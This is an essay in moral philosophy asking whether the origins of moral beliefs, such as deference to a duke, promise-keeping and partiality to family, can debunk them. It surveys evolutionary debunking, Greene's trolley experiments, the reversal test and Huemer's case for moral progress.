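Even a successful debunking argument leaves open whether the belief is true. The tenant might have no good reason to think that dukes deserve reverence, but dukes might deserve it anyway. The argument also doesn't support the opposite view, which may have an unflattering history of its own. The village radical, for example, may despise the duke because of a personal grudge. Kahane also distinguishes between a belief that *is* unjustified and one that nobody *could* justify, since there may be better reasons for a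 belief than the ones people rely on.

He thinks the origins of a moral belief matter most when people have no further reasons to give for it. People support some moral beliefs with others, but eventually reach one they hold only because it seems right to them. If two people disagree at that point, neither has another argument to offer, but explaining why one of them finds his view obvious could move the dispute forward.

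### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Natural selection has influenced everyone, not only the few villages that stewards influence. Street argues that it has shaped human values so heavily that moral realists must explain how it relates to the moral truths they believe in.

As evidence, she points to judgements that people in most cultures make, such as that we have reason to do what helps us survive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should return favours. Creatures who saw kinship as a reason to harm somebody would have left few descendants. People could in principle make very different judgements, for instance that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it, but they commonly make the ones we would expect selection to favour.

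The influence is indirect, because people don't genetically inherit a belief in returning favours. Selection acted on cruder tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, and those tendencies later influenced what people believed. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that the situation called for killing another man's children, and our considered morality would probably be very different. Street admits that the details are speculative, and her argument depends on the outline being roughly right.

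A realist could say that selection had nothing to do with moral truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat could get there, but only by luck. On this view most of our moral judgements are probably mistaken, a conclusion few realists want to accept.

The realist could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. Parents who judged that they should look after their children left more descendants because they looked after them, and the truth of the judgement adds nothing to that explanation. An animal benefits from noticing a fire or a predator because either could kill it, but it is much less clear how it would benefit from noticing a moral truth. The realist's hypothesis also has trouble with values that we now reject.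 Selection explains quite well why humans readily favour their own group over outsiders. But if we think it is false that outsiders matter less, we can't explain this tendency by saying that our ancestors perceived a moral truth.

Realists may object that people reflect on the values evolution gave them and correct them. Street agrees that reflection has changed our values a great deal. But she points out that we can only assess a moral judgement by using other moral judgements, so if selection distorted most of our moral judgements, the ones we use to correct the rest are likely to be distorted too.

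This may be too pessimistic about tools. In *Moral Camouflage or Moral Monkeys?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), the philosopher Peter Railton observes that selection did not favour disinterested inquiry either, yet partial and self-interested humans built science. He suggests that our ability to learn rules may have evolved partly to help us find our place in a hierarchy, and that people have since used it to develop egalitarian norms. If he is right, people can use even an ability that evolved for deference to challenge hierarchy. Street has a reasonable answer, though. A scientist with a bad theory sooner or later gets a surprising result, and it is hard to say what would similarly alert someone with a bad moral theory.

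Street's dilemma is much less threatening to constructivists, who hold that whatever shaped our values also helped to shape the moral truths that apply to us. Because constructivism doesn't treat these truths as independent of our values, Street counts it as a form of antirealism, and takes its ability to avoid the problem as a point in its favour. The view has a drawback in the case of the contented kingdom, where some constructivists have to accept that people who defer may be making no mistake.

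Some philosophers think Street's argument proves too much. According to the course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a common response is that the same reasoning would undermine realism about reasons for *belief*. Most people find it much harder to accept that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes.

*Darwin and moral realism* offers another reply, which considers both the possibility that pleasure is, roughly speaking, usually good and the possibility that it isn't. If it is, realists can explain how evolution led us to a correct belief, because selection made us enjoy the things it made us value. If it isn't, we probably are badly wrong about value, and realists should admit it. The paper concludes that Darwin gives realists nothing new to worry about in either case. This reply only helps people who are already fairly confident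 that pleasure is good, as most people are.

### Why debunking tends to spread

Even if Street is right about selection, her argument doesn't help us choose between deference and promise-keeping, because it applies to both, and to love of one's children as well. Anyone who wants to discredit only some values needs to show that something distorted those values but not the others.

Kahane doubts that evolution can be such a cause. He discusses the philosopher Peter Singer, who as a utilitarian thinks we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, counting everybody's equally. Singer argues that natural selection explains why we care about relatives and people who might return a favour, but not why we have impartial concern for strangers, which he attributes to reason. He therefore thinks that debunking undermines partiality but not utilitarianism.

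Kahane replies by imagining a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his own backyard. A neighbour points out that his backyard is nothing special, so if he is going to count grass, he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is pointless too. Likewise, if selection has discredited our concern for relatives, we can't rescue that concern by extending it to everybody. An egoist could just as well conclude that we should stop caring about other people altogether. But egoism is open to the same objection, because there is an obvious evolutionary explanation of why animals care about themselves.

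Utilitarians also need an account of well-being, and most of them include the belief that pain is bad. Natural selection can explain that belief about as easily as any belief we have. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, uses this against Singer and his co-author Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. If their evolutionary argument defeats partiality, it also defeats the belief that suffering is bad, and if they can defend that belief, their opponents can probably defend partiality in the same way.

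Evolutionary debunking may have limits. Moral beliefs differ a good deal between societies and over time, so selection probably doesn't explain all of them directly. Perhaps we could estimate how much it influenced each belief and reduce our confidence accordingly. Kahane considers this possible but expects debunking to undermine much more than its proponents suppose. Every current moral theory, including utilitarianism, comes from reflection on beliefs that evolution influenced, so he sees no reason to expect any of the familiar theories to survive.

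He adds that debunking arguments of this kind depend on moral realism. Somebody who thinks that our deepest concerns make things valuable won't worry that evolution failed to track an independent truth. A realist who loses an argument with Singer could therefore keep his moral views by giving up realism, though it seems odd that this could settle whether to favour one's children.

A historical cause such as a line of stewards shapes fewer values than natural selection does, so debunking deference by its history need not also debunk parental love. But a historical argument can still count against values that its proponent holds. Singer suggests that people may hold their views on abortion and euthanasia because they grew up in a society that Christianity dominated for two thousand years. Kahane points out that Nietzsche would have called Singer's own utilitarianism a residue of Christian morality.

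### The attempt to use experiments

The psychologist Joshua Greene has tried to debunk moral judgements more selectively, by looking at how people reach different kinds of them. He uses two well-known dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it on to a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the man, even though one person dies and five live in both cases.

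The reluctance to push is a typical deontological intuition, one that treats an act as wrong even when it would produce the best result. Greene suggested that our ancestors lived with hand-to-hand violence for a very long time and evolved a strong aversion to it. Killing people by flipping a switch is too recent for us to have evolved the same reaction. Singer accepted this explanation but thought it made no moral difference whether a method of killing was available a million years ago or only in the last two hundred years.

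Greene, Sommerville, Nystrom and colleagues (2001) reported the first brain-imaging evidence in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*. In each of two experiments, nine people responded to 60 dilemmas in a scanner. Some dilemmas involved "personal" harms like pushing, some involved less direct harms, and some were not moral at all. During the personal dilemmas, brain areas associated with emotion were more active and areas associated with working memory were less active. Participants also took longer to answer when they approved of a personal harm, which the researchers interpreted as the time needed to overcome an emotional reaction.

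McGuire, Langdon, Coltheart and Mackenzie (2009) reanalysed the response-time evidence and found that the difference depended on a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone quickly rejected the harm. Greene accepted their criticism of those data but thought other results supported his theory. In one of his later experiments, participants judged dilemmas while also watching for a particular digit in a stream of numbers. The extra task slowed their utilitarian judgements but not their deontological ones, although it did not make utilitarian judgements less common.

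Bago and De Neys (2019) raised a more serious problem in *The Intuitive Greater Good*. They asked people for one answer under time pressure and then for a considered one. Most people whose considered answer was utilitarian had already given that answer the first time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people usually reach utilitarian judgements by overriding a gut reaction.

Greene's finding about physical force has held up better. In a 2009 study by Greene and colleagues, about 31 per cent of participants approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, while about 63 per cent approved of using a distant switch to drop him through a trapdoor. A 2022 replication in 45 countries by Bago, Kovacs, Protzko and colleagues found an effect of physical force in every group of cultures it compared. So people do seem to judge pushing the man to be worse than dropping him with a switch, whatever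 mental process produces that judgment.

The philosopher Selim Berker (2009) argued in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that none of this science supports Greene and Singer's conclusion. In the best version of their argument that he could find, deontological intuitions respond to whether a harm is up close and personal, this factor is morally irrelevant, and so we should not trust the intuitions. The claim that the factor is irrelevant is a moral judgement, which someone could reach just by thinking about the dilemmas. Once we have accepted it, we don't need to know which part of the brain was active. The argument also favours utilitarianism only if utilitarian intuitions respond to every morally relevant factor, which deontologists deny.

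Greene agreed in his reply, *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), that science can't produce a moral conclusion without a moral premise, but said it can show us what our judgements respond to, which we often don't know. If researchers find that juries treat defendants differently by race, we need only the uncontroversial premise that race is irrelevant to guilt to conclude that something has gone wrong. Similarly, people who refuse to push the man may be surprised to learn how much their judgement depends on the pushing.

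A royalist might accept this about juries but say that rank is nothing like race. Suppose researchers find that villagers condemn a theft by a tenant more harshly than the same theft by a duke. People who think rank is irrelevant to theft will conclude that the villagers are biased. The royalist thinks rank is relevant, so he will conclude only that the villagers are showing the duke proper respect. Greene's method works well where people already agree about what shouldn't matter, but they don't agree about deference.

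Greene also has a more ambitious argument, which the lecture notes *Against Reflective Equilibrium?* reconstruct. Fast mental processes trade some accuracy for speed. They work well enough on familiar problems, but it would be surprising if they were reliable on unfamiliar ones, where we have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience. The notes extend this to the method of reflective equilibrium, which starts from judgements that people don't infer from anything else. If those judgements come from fast processes, building principles around them may be like building a theory of physics around our everyday sense of how objects move. One objection is that we often can't tell which situations are unfamiliar. Railton has also argued that quick reactions may come from a flexible learning system that copes with new situations better than Greene supposes.

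Even if Greene is right, his argument gives the tenant no reason to distrust his own reverence for the duke. The tenant has met dukes and stewards all his life, so his quick reactions to them are probably very good at keeping him out of trouble. But he wants to know whether the duke deserves that reverence.

### What a value does

Srinivasan doubts that a history of our beliefs can show that we lack knowledge. She thinks the most promising argument that it can is that the beliefs are *unsafe*, meaning that we formed them by a method that could easily have led us to false ones. A person who would have had the opposite moral views if she had grown up elsewhere seems to have formed her views this way.

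Srinivasan imagines a critic who tells her that she holds feminist views only because of her education. She can answer that her method was to reflect on women's experiences, not simply to believe what people taught her. The critic will say that she is assuming her views are right in order to show that her method is good. But he has to make a similar assumption to show that it is bad, because nobody can decide what counts as the same method without some view about which beliefs are correct. His own principle, that knowledge requires safety, is also at risk. Philosophers who trained at Oxford in recent years are especially likely to believe it, so by his standards perhaps they should give it up.

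Learning where a belief came from can still make people uncomfortable. Srinivasan thinks this is because someone who learns how easily she might have believed the opposite, and still believes she is right, has to think she was lucky in her upbringing. Sometimes this is easy to accept. We are lucky to have been born after Darwin, and we can expect that William Paley, who saw God's design in nature and died before Darwin was born, would have changed his mind if he had seen the evidence. It is harder to accept when an equally informed and sincere opponent would not change his mind. Even then, it isn't irrational to believe oneself lucky, but people who have already lost confidence in a belief can't use it to show that they were lucky to acquire it.

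She therefore recommends asking what our concepts and values *do*: which practices they support and whose power they entrench. She reads Nietzsche as asking this about modern morality. More recently, the historian Samuel Moyn has taken a similar approach to human rights. He argues that talk of human rights has helped powerful states justify intervening abroad, and has drawn attention away from inequality by concentrating on whether people have enough. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that we might as well blame justice or love for not having done enough to improve the world. Srinivasan answers that Moyn is explaining why this way of talking has been so successful, not blaming human rights for anything, and that he wants people to stop treating human rights as the whole of global justice.

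Values and concepts can also change the people they describe. Srinivasan discusses the legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon, who argued that the law of rape reflects men's understanding of sex but is presented as neutral. If men expect women to be submissive and have the power to act on this, women may become more submissive, and the expectation then looks like an accurate observation. Activists can use the same process to opposite effect by getting people to describe things differently. Calling prostitutes sex workers, for example, prompts people to ask about their labour rights.

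Srinivasan's question is in one respect easier to answer than a debunker's, because we can find out what deference does for the duke without knowing what would make it true that he deserves it. But we still have to decide whether what it does is bad, and Geuss's difficulties with the idea of domination apply here too. Explaining the *success* of a value by its function also requires an account of how the benefits keep it going, as Elster insisted. Srinivasan notes this problem but sets it aside.

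### Concepts we could do without

Most debunking arguments are about beliefs, but a value often depends on a concept, such as honour or nobility. Queloz (2023) argues in *Debunking Concepts* that we can have good reason to give up a concept even if our beliefs involving it are true and justified. Some concepts are faulty because nothing fits them, or because using them requires presupposing something false. Others fail to match the real divisions between things. We can also criticise a concept by asking who needs it and for what.

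Honour is one of Queloz's examples. Some social scientists think the concept was useful to people who owned easily stolen goods such as cattle, could do little to prevent theft, and had no effective state to protect them. Thieves had reason to avoid a man who would avenge even a small theft at great loss to himself. Those of us who have police and insurance do not need honour for this purpose, though we may need it for another. Queloz calls such a combination of concerns, abilities and circumstances a "need matrix", and proposes that we check how much of it still applies to us.

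We can use a value's origin story to identify the need it met, then check whether people still have that need. If people first deferred to lords in exchange for protection, that reason for deference has gone once there are courts and constables. Promises help people who want to make plans together but can't read one another's minds or always enforce an agreement, which still describes nearly everyone.

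Sometimes a concept still serves a need, but the need is somebody else's. Queloz describes a young woman who comes to suspect that the concept of chastity now mainly serves men who want to control women's sexual behaviour. She stops using the concept to decide how to live, but she doesn't conclude that her earlier judgements about who was chaste were false or unsupported. Our tenant might do the same with the concept of insolence. When he hears that his neighbour kept his hat on in front of the steward, he may agree that this was insolent but no longer care.

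Queloz accepts that the result depends on whose concerns we start from. The duke can look at the same history and conclude that the concept of insolence serves him well. For Queloz this is an advantage, because it lets us see the disagreement as a political conflict in which neither side need be wrong about the facts. But it also means that the tenant can't use the history alone to show the duke that he should give up the concept. The tenant would have to argue that people ought not to pursue the duke's concern.

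### What the tenant can conclude

Derek Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, thought that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude doesn't show whether the attitude is justified. But he granted that if we would all have the attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that we all have it is no reason to think it is. Kahane thinks Parfit concedes too little. When a belief rests on intuition alone, an explanation that discredits the intuition leaves us no reason to think the belief is true, so it would be strange to look for a new justification for it.

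The historian's story about the evictions should therefore affect two tenants differently. One reveres the duke because this has always seemed obviously right and everyone he knows agrees. If he accepts that the steward's threats explain both the feeling and the agreement, and that the threats had nothing to do with what dukes deserve, he should stop being confident. The other reveres the duke for judging disputes fairly and opening his granary in a bad winter. The evictions may lower his opinion of the duke's family, but they don't change the fact that the duke opened his granary. He has more reason to ask whether the village could have had a granary without a duke.

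## Can bias towards the status quo be detected one value at a time?

With a complete moral theory, the tenant could work out whether dukes deserve reverence, but nobody in the village has one, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. Several writers have therefore proposed tests that a person can apply to one value while leaving the rest of his morality alone. But anyone who applies such a test has to assume something about what is good, or about which influences on judgement are healthy, and people who disagree about dukes often disagree about these assumptions too.

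### The reversal test

Two Oxford philosophers, Bostrom and Ord (2006), proposed the best-known test in *The Reversal Test*, for a dispute about human enhancement. Suppose doctors could safely and cheaply raise everyone's intelligence. Some people expect the long-run results to be bad, because cleverer people might get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Nobody can calculate these results, so both sides rely on intuition. Supporters of enhancement suspect their opponents of disliking anything new, and the opponents can accuse them of the opposite bias.

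Bostrom and Ord propose that we also ask the opponents whether it would be good to *lower* everyone's intelligence by an equally safe method. Almost nobody thinks so. An opponent who rejects both changes must believe that our present level of intelligence is a local optimum, meaning that a small move either way would make things worse. The general procedure is:

1. Someone thinks that changing a parameter in one direction would have bad consequences overall.
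2. Ask him about changing it in the opposite direction.
3. If he thinks that would be bad too, he has to explain why no change to the parameter could improve matters.
4. If he can't explain it, we have reason to suspect him of status quo bias.

The burden of proof moves because it would be a coincidence if human intelligence were already at a level where a small change in either direction would make things worse. If we plot the goodness of the consequences against intelligence, then wherever the line slopes, a small step changes the goodness by roughly the slope times the size of the step. A step in one direction therefore makes the consequences better, and a step in the other makes them worse. Both directions make them worse only at a peak, and most points on most lines are not peaks.

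People can oppose a change and still pass the test. The philosopher Michael Sandel argues against genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to children they did not design. He also seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like, so he would welcome their having less. The US President's Council on Bioethics did less well. In a 2004 report, it worried that much longer lives might be worth less and wondered whether lives had already become too long. It then said that it did not want shorter lives and denied that the present lifespan was ideal, but did not pursue the question. Bostrom and Ord think it should have given an argument for its position.

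### Four replies

Sometimes there is a good argument for leaving things as they are. Bostrom and Ord discuss four that an opponent of enhancement might give.

He might appeal to evolution. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to a local optimum, because animals with a worse ratio would have left fewer descendants. This puts the burden of proof back on anyone who wants bigger hearts. But the same reasoning works badly for intelligence. Our ancestors did not need to read or do long division. A larger brain also required more food when food was scarce and made childbirth more dangerous, but food is now more plentiful and obstetrics has improved. Natural selection may also never have produced some useful combinations of genes. And it favours traits that lead to more descendants, whether or not they make life better.

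Transition costs are another possible reason. The metric system is better than the American system, but switching might cost the United States more than it would gain. If everyone became four inches taller, we would have to replace a lot of clothes and doorways for no obvious benefit. Someone who gives this reason can accept that a different state would be better and claim only that the disruption of getting there would outweigh the benefits. Bostrom and Ord answer that a society would have to adapt to higher intelligence only once but would benefit from it permanently.

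The opponent could say instead that enhancement is too risky. Uncertainty alone doesn't support him, because the results might be much better than expected as well as much worse. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, a small-brained relative of our ancestors, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could have listed some of the dangers, but could hardly have foreseen benefits such as poetry. So the opponent must show that the possible losses outweigh the possible gains, including the prevention of disasters by more intelligent people.

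The remaining reply is about personal identity. On a person-affecting view of ethics, we should benefit people who exist or will exist anyway, and we have no general reason to create better-off people to replace them. A very large increase in intelligence might turn someone into a different person, which might be bad for the original one. Bostrom and Ord point out that children change enormously as they grow up, and we don't regret it for their sake. The reply also has little force against small improvements. Nobody would eat lead paint to become slightly less intelligent, so a person who refuses to become slightly more intelligent still needs to explain why.

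### The double reversal test

An opponent could still dispute the size of these costs and risks, and his estimates might be biased too. Bostrom and Ord therefore add a second test. It begins with a chemical that gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Nobody can remove the chemical, but scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Most people would say we should use the therapy.

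Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear from the water. Because the therapy is permanent, we will become more intelligent than we were before the disaster if we do nothing. It seems absurd to poison the water to stay as we are. But letting our intelligence rise has much the same consequences as using the therapy would have had if the water had always been clean. So if the rise is good here, it would presumably have been good in that case too.

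The example separates two things that people mean by the status quo. One is the present level of intelligence, which we protect by using the therapy. The other is whatever will happen if we don't interfere, which we protect by not poisoning the water. Usually the two coincide, so it is hard to tell which one attracts us. Here, keeping the present level would require poisoning the water, and hardly anyone wants to keep it enough to do that.

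The double test also answers all four replies at once. A person who decides, all things considered, that we should not add the poison has already taken account of transition costs, risks, evolution and identity. He could still argue that the two cases differ, perhaps because people in the poisoned city have had years to get used to the therapy and would find the rise less upsetting. Bostrom and Ord accept that this is possible but doubt that it could matter enough to justify opposing enhancement.

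Both tests concern only consequences. Someone who thinks enhancement is wrong regardless of its results can ignore the tests, and so can someone who thinks we have reason to preserve valuable things because they exist. The philosopher Jacob Nebel defends a preference of the second kind.

### Turning deference up and down

The reversal test gives different results for two of our three examples. Most people think it would be worse if people broke more promises and better if they kept more, so their support for promise-keeping doesn't look like status quo bias. Partiality to family looks more suspect, because many parents think it would be bad to spend much less on their own children and more on strangers, and also bad to do the reverse. They have to explain why they already strike the right balance, and some will find this difficult.

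Deference to rank is harder to test, because it has no obvious scale. We could use the depth of the tenants' bows. If a royalist thinks that shallower bows would be bad, we can ask whether deeper ones would be good. If he says yes, he passes, but he has shown only that he consistently favours deeper bows. If he says no, he has to explain why the present depth is ideal, which he will probably struggle to do. But he and the village radical disagree about whether birth entitles anyone to reverence at all, and we can't test that by asking about slightly more or slightly less of it.

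Other scales include the number of public offices reserved for nobles and the number of disputes the duke may settle without a court. The royalist might pass on one and fail on another, and we would have to decide which measures deference. It isn't even clear what the reverse of deference is, since it could be a little less deference, none, contempt for dukes, or dukes bowing to tenants.

Bostrom and Ord limit the simple test to a "continuous parameter" and warn that it is less decisive about large changes, because a wide range of the parameter is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Abolishing hereditary rank is a large change, so the test is more useful for judging small adjustments to deference than for judging the radical's proposal to get rid of it.

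Social norms also raise a problem for the point about graphs. If everyone in a country drives on the left, it would be bad for everyone to drift towards the middle of the road or into the ditch, so the present position really is a local optimum. But keeping right would be just as good, and it would also be a local optimum if everyone already did it. When people adjust their behaviour to each other, almost any established arrangement can become a local optimum. A village where only some people bow may well have more quarrels than one where everybody bows or one where nobody does. The royalist who opposes every small change could therefore be right about each change and still be wrong that deference is worth keeping.

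The double reversal test can do a little better. Suppose three good harvests, for which people credit the duke, threaten to make the village more deferential than anyone wants, so the villagers elect a spokesman who keeps his hat on when he argues with the steward. When the harvests return to normal, deference will fall below its old level if the spokesman stays in office. If the villagers still think they should keep his post, they have some reason to believe that they should have elected a spokesman before the good harvests.

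This would be useful to a tenant who had never thought about the matter. A committed royalist will say that the villagers should abolish the post. That answer isn't absurd in the way that poisoning the water is, because almost everyone agrees that brain damage is bad, but the villagers don't agree that insolence is good. The villagers' own answer is also less informative than it looks, because after ten years with a spokesman they may have come to value him for his own sake, much as their grandparents came to value bowing. If they want to keep him, that may reflect attachment to the new status quo.

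### Would people accept it if they knew where it came from?

Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, proposed a way to test beliefs that justify power without using a scale. He took the idea from critical theory, the tradition of social criticism that Geuss wrote about. In an essay published in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), Williams endorsed the principle that people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count if that power produced their acceptance. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he turned the principle into the question of whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it.

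Some tenants believe that their duke's family is fit to rule. A historian explains to them that they learned this from a parson the duke appointed and from parents who were afraid of losing their leases. If the tenants then say they believed it only because the duke's people kept telling them so, their earlier acceptance doesn't support the duke's rule. If they say that the parson was biased but the duke does judge disputes fairly, their acceptance may still support it.

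Williams's test improves on the debunking arguments in one way, because the tenants decide for themselves and nobody has to prove that the steward's pressure was insensitive to some independent moral truth. It also focuses on a particularly suspicious kind of cause, which is power that leads people to accept its own justification. A schoolteacher has power over her pupils and causes them to believe in long division, but long division doesn't justify her power. We have a better reason to worry when a duke causes people to believe that dukes should have power.

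Promise-keeping would probably pass. People who grow up under courts that enforce contracts learn to take contracts seriously, but most of them could recognize this influence and still see why they should keep their word. A worker who came to believe that employers had taught him to respect *unfair* contracts might reasonably stop respecting those but still believe in keeping his other promises.

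Williams saw that the difficulty is deciding when power has "produced" a belief in the relevant way. Suppose the duke pays for a village school. A tenant learns to read there, studies several histories of the county, and concludes that it did better under dukes than without them. He would not have reached this conclusion without the duke's money. Most of us would still distinguish him from a tenant whose teacher beat him until he praised the duke. To tell education from indoctrination in less obvious cases, we need some view about which influences improve people's judgement.

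The tenants also have to judge the historian's story by the values they already have. Those who revere the duke most may hear about the evictions and think the steward was only doing his duty. Their belief survives the test because the duke's power was so effective. Other people may give up a good belief because its history embarrasses them. A man might learn that his government taught him to condemn slavery partly to discredit a rival country, and feel foolish for having listened, but he would be wrong to conclude anything about slavery from that.

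### Which intuitions should we distrust?

Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, offers a list of warning signs. Michael Huemer is a moral realist who thinks that all our moral knowledge comes ultimately from intuitions, by which he means how things seem to us when we think about them, before we start reasoning. Many philosophers who think this defend something close to common-sense morality. Huemer thinks they should be more willing to revise it, because some intuitions are much more likely than others to come from bias. He recommends that we:

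- rely on a large body of intuitions that fit together, and not put great weight on any single one;
- avoid intuitions that few people share, that are specific to our own culture, or that praise our own society's practices and condemn those of others;
- distrust intuitions that favour behaviour likely to promote reproduction, especially if they fit badly with our other intuitions;
- distrust intuitions that favour ourselves.

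Street argued that we can correct suspect moral judgements only by using others that are equally suspect. One of Huemer's two answers is that psychological facts can weaken an intuition without any moral premise. If I learn that my culture programmed me to disapprove of something, I have less reason to rely on my disapproval.

His other answer is that agreement can be informative even among unreliable sources. Suppose six witnesses to a robbery each report the licence number of the getaway car. Four give different numbers, but two give the same one. There are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible numbers with six letters or digits, and 15 pairs of witnesses, so the chance that any two would agree by random guessing is about 1 in 145 million. The detective should believe the two who agree, even though most of the witnesses are wrong. Likewise, if a third of our intuitions were accurate and the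 others were wrong in various directions, the accurate ones might stand out because they fit together.

The witnesses' agreement was evidence because the detective interviewed them separately. The tenants all grew up in one village under one steward, so their intuitions about rank, gratitude and order could fit together because they have the same source. To use agreement as evidence, a tenant would have to compare intuitions with people whom the duke's family had never influenced, but another ruling family might have shaped those people's intuitions.

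Huemer's favourite application is sexual morality. People have strong feelings about it, their attitudes follow local custom, and natural selection can explain many of the attitudes that custom does not. He concludes that we should probably reject most conventional sexual morality, except where it applies general principles of benevolence and respect.

The list gives a stranger result for deference. Huemer mentions social hierarchy as a subject on which biology has probably influenced us, so reverence for rank is suspect on that ground. The warning about self-interest applies to a duke's reverence for rank but not to his tenant's, because the tenant loses money and dignity by it. It applies much better to the village radical, who would gain if everybody came to believe in equality. A person who used this warning alone would trust the tenant who bows more than the tenant who refuses to. The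 critics of ideology were mainly worried about people who hold values that go against their own interests, and a check for selfishness won't detect those values.

Partiality to family is the kind of value Huemer tells us to distrust, since it favours behaviour that spreads our genes. Promise-keeping is also useful to a social animal, but it is less suspect because it fits well with what most people think about honesty and fairness. These are reasons to be less confident in the suspect values, but they don't show which of those values are mistaken.

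Huemer puts most trust in what he calls formal intuitions, which limit moral theories without praising or condemning anything. One is that "better than" is transitive, so if peace is better than a truce and a truce is better than war, peace must be better than war. Another is that if two acts are each wrong, it is wrong to do both. Such principles can conflict with more specific beliefs. Suppose one act would take a unit of well-being from Ann and give two to Ben, and another would take a unit from Ben and give two to Ann. Someone who thinks it wrong to harm one person for a slightly greater benefit to another might condemn each act. But if we do both, Ann and Ben each gain a unit. That person has to give up the principle about doing both, condemn a combination of acts that hurts nobody, or define the forbidden kind of harm more carefully.

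Even the most promising formal principle on Huemer's list doesn't settle whether dukes should have a special status. The principle is that two things that are the same in every non-moral respect must be the same morally. A royalist can accept this and reply that the duke and the tenant do differ in a non-moral respect, because one of them had a duke for a father.

### Beliefs that resist evaluation

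The psychologist Keith Stanovich gives blunter advice in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He thinks of beliefs and desires as memes, which are units of culture that spread from person to person. A meme can spread because it is true or helps the people who hold it, but also merely because it is good at spreading. He recommends avoiding memes that harm us physically, seeking true beliefs, and being careful about desires that would prevent us from acquiring others later. He also tells us to avoid memes that resist evaluation.

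In the village, it is reasonable to check whether a value discourages people from questioning it. If the parson teaches that it is wicked even to wonder whether the duke deserves reverence, tenants will go on revering him whether he deserves it or not. Bostrom made a similar point about norms that discourage people from discussing other norms. A value that people have long criticised openly has at least survived some criticism.

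Good values can resist evaluation too. We would think less of a mother who regularly reviewed whether her son deserved her love, and a man who reconsiders every promise when it falls due makes a poor business partner. Part of the point of a promise is to settle the question. Stanovich could reply that people who refuse to reconsider a *particular* promise can still freely discuss whether promising is a good practice, as philosophers have for centuries, whereas the parson forbids that general discussion as well.

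But modern societies also discourage general discussion of some questions. A politician who wondered aloud whether slavery had its merits would lose his job, and few of us would think this a reason to doubt that slavery is wrong. People may shut down a question because they are afraid of the answer, or because earlier generations answered it through great suffering and nobody wants to repeat that. We can use Stanovich's advice to identify values that have not been examined, but we still have to examine them, and we will need other values to judge them by.

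### What have people given up as they learned more?

We could also look at history. If people tend to abandon a value as their societies become better informed, it was probably protecting something that couldn't survive scrutiny, and we might look for current values that resemble it. Deference to hereditary rank does badly on this test, while promise-keeping does very well.

Huemer gives the fullest defence of the assumption behind it, in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. He argues that societies have been moving towards liberal values for centuries. By liberal values he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. The European murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has outlawed slavery, mostly in the past two hundred years. No country in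 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. Huemer doesn't think this can be a coincidence, because the changes concern many different issues yet fit one moral outlook, and they have happened almost everywhere.

Huemer's explanation is that liberal values are correct and people are slowly finding this out. Most people can't reason far beyond the values they grew up with, but in every generation some are a little less biased than the rest and notice an error. John Locke saw that it was wrong to persecute people of other religions, though he still would not tolerate atheists. Once a society had accepted Locke's position, the next reformers could more easily extend tolerance to atheists. Huemer thinks reformers also tend to win because the people who see through their society's errors are often intelligent and influential.

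Eric Schwitzgebel, another philosopher, is inclined to accept the general picture but questions this account of reformers in a blog post, *are social elite moral experts* (2016). We may remember the reformers whose views won and forget the rest. Eminent people have campaigned for eugenics and empire, but we don't usually call them moral reformers.

The economist Robin Hanson attacked the explanation itself in *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He says that if people were rationally learning moral truths, their beliefs should not move steadily in one direction. Suppose I am 60 per cent confident that deference is wrong, and I know that reading ten more books will, on average, make me 80 per cent confident. Then I should be 80 per cent confident already. A perfectly rational person can't predict which way he will next change his mind, so his opinions should resemble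 a random walk rather than the steady trend Huemer describes.

This objection is less damaging than it looks, because the people in Huemer's account aren't perfectly rational. They can move only slightly away from their parents' beliefs, so if their parents were badly wrong, we should expect many small changes in the same direction over the generations.

Hanson's positive proposal is stronger. Researchers who compare values across countries find that one of the two main ways countries' values differ is closely related to wealth. Richer countries score higher on it, and a country's score rises as it grows richer, suddenly if the wealth comes suddenly. According to Hanson, this one factor covers a great many of the changes that Huemer wants to explain. It also explains why countries differ at the same time, which moral learning does not explain very well, since people in one country could learn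 from people in another.

Huemer had considered something like this and objected that the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure, yet they oppressed everybody else. He also doubted that evolution could have given us a tendency to become liberal in prosperous societies, because until recently there weren't any. Hanson replies that a country's wealth and a person's wealth often have different effects. For example, rich countries have far fewer births than poor ones, even though rich people within a country have about as many children as their neighbours. So we can't infer much from rich aristocrats in poor countries about what happens when a whole country gets rich. We can also see that wealth changes values without knowing how our genes allow it.

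The psychiatrist Scott Alexander suggests some mechanisms in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue between two invented speakers. One of them argues that it is easy to be principled without temptation. The American South could grow cotton and the North could not, and the South was where people worked out elaborate justifications for slavery. She adds that a few highly trained knights once decided battles, but later anybody with a gun could make a difference, which gave ordinary people more power and probably encouraged ideas of equality. If she is right, tenants may have stopped revering dukes because dukes could no longer frighten them, without learning anything new about what dukes deserve.

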